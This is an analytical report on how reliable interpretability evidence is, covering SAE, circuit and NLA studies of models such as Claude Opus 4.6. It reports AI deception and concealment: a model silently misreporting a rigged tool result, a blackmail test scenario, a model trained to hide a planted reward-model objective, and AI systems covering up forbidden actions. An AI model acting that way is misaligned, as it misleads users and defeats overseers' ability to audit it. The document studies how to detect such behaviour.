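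The researchers first worked from the network to the explanation. They tried every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of their neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each intermediate step when values were swapped in and out. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

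The problem was worse in larger networks. As the inner layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation, and preferring the simplest did not settle which one to choose.

These totals overstate the practical problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, and a safety reviewer may not care where a computation happens. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to perform many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might not have this problem, but they want anyone who thinks so to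 show why.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which a model receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An analyst tests a circuit by switching off everything outside it. With $B$ off, the output still equals $X$, so the circuit $\{A\}$ reproduces the model's output perfectly. So do $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$, and choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. A developer who found $\{A\}$ and disabled $A$ to remove the behaviour would see no change.

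A different experiment distinguishes the candidate circuits. If the analyst forces $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the real model outputs 1 but the circuit $\{B\}$ predicts 0, which rules out $\{B\}$. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, leaving only $\{A,B\}$. The analyst here knew where to intervene, but in a large network, finding interventions that distinguish the candidates is an open problem.

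### Cherry-picked demonstrations

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, raises the less technical objection that developers show off examples that suit their tools. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper came out later that month and applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The Manifold prediction-market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces his list.

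| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it, in his view? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through SAE features and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that running a model through its SAE removes unforeseen abilities | 20% | No |
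| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Use an SAE to detect anomalies without special training | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits, not ones picked to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

For each thing Casper had considered, $p$ was the probability he gave that the paper would do it. He added $1-p$ points if the paper did it and subtracted $p$ points if it did not. The total was $0.26 - 1.00 = -0.74$. He praised the experiments but said the paper fell short of his expectations. He also began to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did.

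The score is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is the number of items the paper achieved (3) minus the number his probabilities implied (3.74). If the ten items were independent, this exact outcome was the most likely under his probabilities, at about 25%. Anthropic did roughly what he had forecast. He also said that two of the missing items, the fine-tuning and the removal of unforeseen abilities, would not really have counted as interpretability.

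His better argument is about which items the paper achieved. Researchers had done all three before, and by his account none could show that SAEs beat other ways of doing the same job. Some readers replied that it was worth learning whether SAEs work on a large model at all, especially as outsiders could not run that experiment. That reply is fair, but it defends the paper's value as science and leaves open how useful SAEs are for safety. A year later, a Manifold market on whether anyone had achieved at least eight of the ten items resolved "no". The person who ran the market presumed that answer and invited objections, so the resolution is not based on a careful count.

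The same objection applies to the three monitoring episodes in Anthropic's April card. Monitoring a model during training is a practical task, but to meet Casper's standard, Anthropic would also have to show that the features catch problems missed by a cheaper method, such as asking another model to read the transcripts.

### What disclosure would cure

If a developer published every setting, seed and discarded run, this would help most with estimation error. A reader who knows that the analyst tried 40 combinations of layer and dictionary can adjust for 40 tries, much as the salmon researchers adjusted for voxels, or can check whether the other 39 agree. Mahale's circuit study measures how much such choices matter. Publication would not help with the forking paths that Gelman and Loken describe, because they leave no discarded runs to publish, but a plan filed in advance might help. Disclosure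 would also deal with cherry-picking, as long as it covered all the examples and the rule for choosing among them. It would not provide a comparison with a simpler method if nobody had made one.

Disclosure would reveal misspecification but not correct it. If the April card had reported the SAE's reconstruction error, for instance, readers could see how much of the activation the features leave out, but reporting the error would not improve the SAE.

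Even with full disclosure, a measurement may not support the claim based on it. Someone could publish the layer, the sentences, the seed and the code for a sentiment probe, but readers wouldn't learn that a random network does about as well unless someone ran one. The same is true of the description scores that Heap and colleagues tested.

Disclosure helps least with non-identifiability, where more than one explanation fits the same evidence. Méloux and colleagues released their code and counted every explanation they could find, but that didn't show which one was right. An honest developer could report all the explanations that fit, or write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit", but choosing between the explanations takes new experiments.

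How much this matters depends on the claim. A probe that detects a hidden trigger, such as the date in the insecure-code experiment, has to work on new prompts but need not be the only correct account of the model. The critics' case is much stronger against a claim that a model was honest because its deception feature did not activate, since another dictionary that fits equally well might contain a deception feature that did. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the perfect circuits give the same outputs for them. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so explanations that make the same predictions on every test prompt may make different ones on the prompts users send later.

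## The case for exploratory work checked by other methods

The people who build interpretability tools argue that researchers should run experiments to distinguish between rival explanations. In their view, a finding can start as a hunch from an unreliable tool and become credible later, when a separate method gives the same answer or the finding helps with a real task. They consider these checks much more important than how the analyst arrived at the hunch.

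### Why not fix the method first

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes some of its work informally. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of short posts from June, asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The main argument for exploratory work is that the methods keep changing. SAEs looked like the way forward in 2023. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature labelled "God" might activate on anything faintly religious, or on text with no logical connection to religion. A regulator who wrote a protocol in early 2024 might well have required SAE analysis.

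Even the hypothesis behind SAEs, that models use the same numbers to represent many concepts, is in dispute. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for it and that most neurons in large language models each represent one central concept. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls this an important update but thinks the hype was excessive in places. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving.

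This is a good argument against locking the whole field into one method, but a weaker one against asking an analyst to write down this month's plan before carrying it out.

### From activations to sentences

The practitioners' approach is easiest to judge on a worked case. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published the method behind the activation verbalizer that Anthropic had used in its April system card. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the reconstruction error small:

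$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's text, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the rebuilt activation is no closer to the original than the average is, and 1 if it matches the original perfectly. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

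The loss doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable. The text is readable mostly because of how training began. Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote summaries of text snippets, with instructions to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended, and the two halves learned to translate between these summaries and the matching activations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for text that led to better reconstructions. The researchers admit that the summary prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They also tested whether the two halves had developed a private code by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. These changes did little harm to the reconstruction, so the two halves probably didn't develop one.

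The explanations contain many false claims about the text the model has just read. For example, one might name a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers read for recurring themes. They tested these rules on claims about the text, which can be checked directly. It is unknown whether the rules also work for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones that matter for safety.

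### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. Across five transcripts in five languages, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not, and later found such examples in the training data.

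This is the most convincing case, because the explanations led to a prediction about something outside the model, and the search could have found nothing. It also supports exploratory work, since nobody would have thought to preregister a hypothesis about Russian. The cause is still slightly uncertain, because a huge training set contains many kinds of error. Retraining without the faulty examples would be a stronger test.

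In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to compute a simple sum, whose answer is 491, with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active as the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the model's answer than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

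The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. That conclusion may well be right, but the graph supports only the account of where 491 came from, and a safety reviewer would care more about whether the model planned to deceive.

Two demonstrations on Opus 4.6 used the NLA to change behaviour. In the first, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet, and the NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. This worked about half the time. The edited explanation contained the new rhyme, so the steering could simply have made "mouse" more likely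 everywhere.

The second demonstration avoided that problem. A system prompt promised a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, leaving "even" alone, and odd answers became more common than with a random steering vector. However, the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it on Anthropic's public interface.

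### How independent the checks were

Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method reports a mechanism 80% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when it does not. One positive result multiplies the odds that the mechanism exists by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the methods' errors are independent, two positive results multiply the odds by 16. If the second method always repeats the first one's mistakes, two positive results multiply the odds by only 4.

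| Finding | Main check | Same prompt or transcript? | Uses the NLA itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching languages | Search of the training data | No | No |
| Ignoring the tool's result | Attribution graph | Yes | No |
| Planning the rhyme | Steering with an edited explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking the reward | Steering with an edited explanation | Yes | Yes |

Steering with an edited explanation shows that the text has some causal connection to behaviour. But the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer, so it is not an independent check on what the activation means. The rhyme-planning finding has some separate support, since earlier Anthropic work had found the same kind of planning in another Claude model. Anthropic's own researchers ran all the checks in the table, and they knew what the NLA had suggested. The company has released training code and NLAs for several open models,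 so outsiders can test the method, though not on the Claude transcripts.

### Checking a belief that nobody can look up

Evaluation awareness is harder to corroborate because there is no record of what a model believed. In one staged scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA explanations described the situation as a constructed scenario designed to manipulate it.

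Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied conditions that should affect whether the model believes it is being tested. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model toward or away from recognizing a test, and rewrote prompts to look more realistic. The NLA measure generally moved in the expected direction, although several differences from rewriting were within the noise. A measure unrelated to evaluation awareness would probably have failed at least one of these checks.

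The absolute numbers are much less reliable. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations showed awareness, a rule they call arbitrary. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of showing awareness, the rule would flag about 40% of transcripts, compared with about 10% if it used ten tokens. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test, so it misses some cases.

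The rule also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor and reported that 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The researchers advise using the measure only for comparisons, but Anthropic's April summary had given an absolute rate, the 29%, from the same kind of tool.

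### The usefulness test

Two interpretability methods can agree without being useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to ask whether a method helps with a task that people would care about even if they had never heard of interpretability, and whether it can compete with simpler methods. Nanda (2025) calls this a more pragmatic vision in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction.

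The team had already applied the test to SAEs, in which it had invested heavily. In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model, and testing them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to generalize better than an ordinary linear probe, because its inputs would include fewer irrelevant details.

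The linear probe instead generalized better. On 3,850 new prompts, it scored about 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers with five or more SAE features came close but generally scored lower, and their scores dropped more on the new material.

The researchers' flexibility makes this result more convincing, because choices that favoured the SAEs cannot explain why the SAEs lost. After a disappointing start, the researchers retrained the SAEs on chat data, varied the training recipe and tried two ways of picking features. The SAEs improved but still did worse than the probe. However, the probe was so close to perfect that the SAEs could realistically have tied at best.

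The SAEs did help the team find flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed flaws like this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The team notes that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs.

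Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and the last-named author of the NLA paper, objected that even a perfect SAE might not win this kind of contest, so losing it reveals little about SAEs. The DeepMind researchers had come to share some of that doubt. They decided to put less work into SAEs because of a run of disappointing results, including other groups', rather than because of this one. The score on a usefulness test is hard to fudge, but the analyst still chooses the task, and the researchers warn that success on one task may not carry over to less cherry-picked ones.

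### Searching for a planted objective

One way to check exploratory work is to have someone else set the task and hide the answer. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a blind auditing game, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective that the organisers had planted and so already knew.

The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model (a system that scores a chatbot's answers during training) would score highly. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it acquired this objective in training. The training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and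 to conceal this.

A blinded team can still choose any layer, feature or prompt, but it cannot keep adjusting its settings until the right answer appears, because it does not know which answer is right. It also cannot redefine success afterwards, because the organisers fixed the answer before the team began. A persuasive account of the wrong objective still counts as a failure. None of the Opus 4.6 cases were blinded in this way.

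Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that success on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, had been a good baseline in the game. He took this as a sign that such investigations need interpretability less than he had thought.

The NLA paper returned to the same task with an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the game. With an NLA, the agent could identify the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. An SAE trained on the same kind of generic text did not help. The NLA added nothing when the agent could search just the pretraining documents, because the agent found the fictional paper almost at once. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the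 agent found.

The agent was blind in this experiment, but the researchers knew from earlier work that a layer just before the model's midpoint contained a feature for reward-model bias, and they trained the NLA there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in their tests on other Claude models, revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to use in choosing the right layer.

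The researchers also added a clause to the grader to reward evidence from a model's internals, after finding that an earlier version gave such evidence too little credit. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader until its grades matched theirs, and froze it before scoring all the runs. Freezing it was good practice, but the new clause still favours the kind of tool under test. Reporting scores from both versions would show how much the clause helps that tool.

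### The turn to present-day safety work

Anthropic now wants more of this practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explains that his team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more attention to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

He gives two reasons that bear on how far anyone can check the results. First, models may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

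An investigator of such an incident cannot wait for the field to agree on a protocol, which strengthens the case for exploration. But the findings are harder to corroborate. A model's written reasoning is an obvious check on claims about its internal activity, and Lindsey worries that this check is getting weaker. Anthropic also uses these investigations in public accounts of its own incidents, so it has more at stake in the results than when it studies how a model writes a rhyming couplet.

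### Choosing the check afterwards

The practitioners' approach has no rule for which checks to run or what to do when they disagree. An analyst with a hunch can try an SAE, a probe, steering, an attribution graph and a reworded prompt. If each has a 20% chance of seeming to support a false hunch, and their errors are unrelated, there is a 67% chance that at least one will seem to support it. A report that mentioned only the supporting check would appear to corroborate the hunch. Researchers could measure the real rate by running the same checks on hunches they know to be false, much as the Dead Salmons paper proposes running analyses on random networks.

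Anthropic's treatment of the verbalizer is a mild example of the problem. In April, when neither an SAE nor a probe gave the verbalizer much support, the researchers suspected that the SAE was too small and called the probe noisy. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted strong agreement between SAE features and NLA explanations in the NLA's favour, although broad features are easy to match and they noted that SAE features tend to be broad and the explanations more specific. Each of these judgements is reasonable, and readers know about the disagreements only because Anthropic disclosed them. But Anthropic has not said what result from an SAE or a probe would make it doubt the verbalizer.

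## How far layer, dictionary size, threshold and metric change the result

Researchers can find out how much an analytic choice matters by changing it and rerunning the analysis. A multiverse analysis does this for every defensible specification and reports the full spread of results. Mahale's study of circuits, a single-author preprint from August 2026, applies this method to one behaviour of one small model. Other researchers have separately tested the choices behind SAEs, steering and feature scores.

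### One behaviour, 15,840 specifications

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would give the same account of how the model works. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems, and he argues that an account is not fit to file if it depends on who did the analysis. He tested this on GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like the one about Mary and John.

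| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Rule for finding the circuit | 7 |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Altered prompts that supply replacement values | 4, for the five types of ablation that use them |
| Metric | 4 |
| Size threshold | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed, which selects the prompts sampled | 5 |

One of the seven circuit-finding rules crashed every time. Mahale did not fix it because he was testing the software as published, so the planned 18,480 specifications fell to 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold, so only 7,561 produced a claim.

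A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement. It said which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications and $n_c$ is the number that give claim $c$. Suppose that of ten specifications, six give "early", three give "late" and one gives "middle". Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 agree. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is therefore 1 − 36/90, or 60%, even though most of the specifications give the same answer.

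In Mahale's study the flip rate was 73.2%, compared with the roughly 89% expected if nine claims were equally common. Of the specifications that produced a claim, 41.1% gave the most common one, "early layers, distributed", and 28.5% gave the second most common, "late layers, sparse". Two analysts using defensible settings could therefore disagree about whether the same behaviour in the same model comes from early or late layers.

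Mahale then worked out how often pairs would still disagree if everyone agreed on one of the choices.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Rule for finding the circuit | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric affects the final claim most, but fixing it leaves most of the disagreement between claims. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already found, in Mahale's summary, that seemingly insignificant details of ablation greatly change the score for how well a circuit reproduces the model. Mahale used their software and traced the differences through to the final claim. The combination of ablation and altered prompts explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, while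 the metric explained less than 1%. A regulator who looked only at the circuits would standardize the ablation, which would barely reduce the disagreement between claims.

### How circuit size inflates the disagreement

The circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, nearly a third of the model's connections. The 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections all led to the same claim, which, judging by Mahale's counts, must have been "early layers, distributed". These circuits make up 87% of the cases behind that claim. Much of the contradiction between the early-layer and late-layer claims therefore comes from the difference between very large circuits and small ones. Both claims could be partly right if the few most important connections are in late layers and many minor ones are in early layers.

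When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, which is still above the 20% limit he had set in advance. This figure averages over very different cases. With size left in the claim, the rate for circuits of equal size is 27.5% overall, but it is zero for the two largest sizes and between 34% and 58% for each of the others. Without the two largest, the rate is about 45%, which is more useful to a safety reviewer because nobody would offer a circuit of 10,000 connections as an explanation.

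The circuits contain real information. Random sets of connections of the same size had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for the circuits the software found. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but that was far more than expected by chance.

The disagreement between circuits would matter less if they were different descriptions of one mechanism, but Mahale found that they were not interchangeable. Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits matched on 60% of prompts, but chance would produce almost all of that agreement given how often each circuit was right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

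The study is limited to one task on an old, tiny model, and as of August, Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it. The threshold also removed 52% of the specifications. It removed 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does alone, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's answers suffer without the circuit. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied about half of the surviving results instead of a quarter. A more even mix could change both the flip rate and how far the choice of metric outweighs the other choices.

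### Dictionary size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger SAE dictionary merely splits the features of a smaller one into finer versions (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from one dictionary to another. If adding a feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the feature carried information the smaller SAE had missed.

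They classed a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) were new compared with the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with the smallest dictionary reconstructed activations noticeably worse on text where that feature was active. Part of the 43% is expected, because the larger dictionary has twice as many places to fill. But the result does show that a small dictionary can lack a concept altogether.

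This supports Anthropic's suspicion that its SAE was too small to learn a feature for awareness of a grader, but a larger SAE might not have learned a clean one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. The sparsity penalty favours using fewer features at once, so the larger SAE can end up with no feature for "blue".

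Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations by training a second, smaller SAE on the feature directions of a large one. It split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The smaller SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the large SAE's directions, so the breakdown is incomplete. Leask and colleagues recommend that analysts try several sizes and pick one that suits the task. This is sensible for research, but it gives a developer another setting to choose after seeing the results.

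### Sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some sparsity settings make an SAE learn wrong features. They built artificial activations from known features so they could check the SAE's dictionary against them. Most researchers instead treat sparsity as a trade-off, where fewer active features make an activation easier to read and more make the reconstruction more accurate.

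One test used five features, with two active on average, and one of the five tended to appear with each of the others. The researchers started an SAE from the correct dictionary but allowed only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary, and the other four features each came to include part of the fifth. With so few active features allowed, the SAE could reduce its error by building the correlation into the features.

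A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When only five could be active, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. An analyst who picked the dictionary with the lower error would have rejected the correct one.

Nobody knows the correct number of active features per token for a real language model. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, probes built from a few SAE features worked best when about 200 features were active per token, and the researchers' measure of feature mixing began to rise sharply below that. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. If the same holds in larger models, a "deception" feature in a very sparse SAE might also partly represent things that often appear alongside deception in the training text, such as crime fiction.

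Sparsity can also change the answer to a research question. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and asked whether those with easily described features were also better for steering. The rank correlation between the two was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 with 160 and −0.22 with 520. Only the first differed significantly from zero, and each was based on only 15 SAEs. An analyst who tested a single sparsity level could therefore report a clear relationship or none, depending on the level they chose.

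### Random seed

The random seed is an arbitrary choice, so any effect it has on the results is a problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if two separate comparisons matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of features were shared on Pythia-160m and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

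Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a description score of 0.865 out of 1, and the other SAE had no equivalent. So a feature with a good description may still not appear in another run.

The result depends heavily on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

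| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with a penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser test that compares only the directions the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. The models, the parts of the layer and the dictionary sizes also differed.

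In the table, allowing more active features made Top-k dictionaries less reproducible, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few produces the wrong features. A developer who lowered the number could therefore get a more reproducible dictionary whose features are consistently wrong.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found, reassuringly, that switching off unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than switching off stable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable features. Unstable features more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, they also covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided it in different ways.

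Those results are averages over text, so they don't show whether a particular deception feature would reappear. A feature for concealing a forbidden action might rarely activate, and so barely affect the average, yet matter a great deal in a single transcript. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, which is a reason to worry that rare safety features are unstable.

### Layer and steering strength

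The share of reproducible features also depends on the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability generally decreased in later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, though not always in Pythia. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers of their models and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

The choice of layer can also determine whether a finding appears. In the blind auditing game, only the NLA trained near the model's midpoint revealed the planted objective. An SAE trained on a different layer might have included the grader feature missing from Anthropic's SAE, or it might have missed other features.

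Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic had raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation, and the model's advice on reaching a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering, but its effects were fragile and depended on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble telling features on similar themes apart. They assume that similar models learn similar features, so their results are only indirect evidence about Claude.

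This fragility weakens steering as a check on a feature's label, because an analyst who thinks a feature represents bridges can increase its activation until the model mentions a bridge, then stop.

Wang and colleagues used a safeguard from an existing benchmark. They tried six steering strengths on five instructions, kept the best, and scored it on five others. This stops an analyst from choosing the strength on the same examples that support the claim, but it doesn't make steering any less fragile.

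### Thresholds

There is less evidence about activation thresholds, although the invented deception example shows that they can reverse a comparison. In his informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses his team examined in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He says the figure depends on how far into the weak activations the analyst looks. A "Titanic" neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, and the analyst has to decide whether that counts as one job or several. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number and thinks that why things share a neuron matters more.

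Thresholds also affect the studies that measure these problems. Leask and colleagues set their cut-off for a matching feature at 0.7 for GPT-2 but at 0.4 for Gemma 2, after exploring the data. Gerasimov and colleagues used 0.7 and then varied it. A stricter cut-off made every type of SAE look less stable but didn't change their ranking. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any figure for the percentage of features that are stable.

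### Scoring pipelines

Analysts often judge features with automated description scores like the ones Heap and colleagues used. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much such scores depend on the scoring method. They used about 250 features per experiment from SAEs on Pythia-160m and Apertus-8B, and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

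$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{between}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{within}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{between}}$ is the variance from differences between features that persist across methods, and $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the analyst changes the method. If these variances are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero when the scores show no such persistent differences.

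The study tested four kinds of score. Simulation predicts how strongly a feature activates on each token, and detection predicts which texts activate it. Fuzzing checks whether an analyst has marked the right tokens, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the named concept. Each table cell gives the ICC for Pythia, followed by the ICC for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
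|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random sample of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

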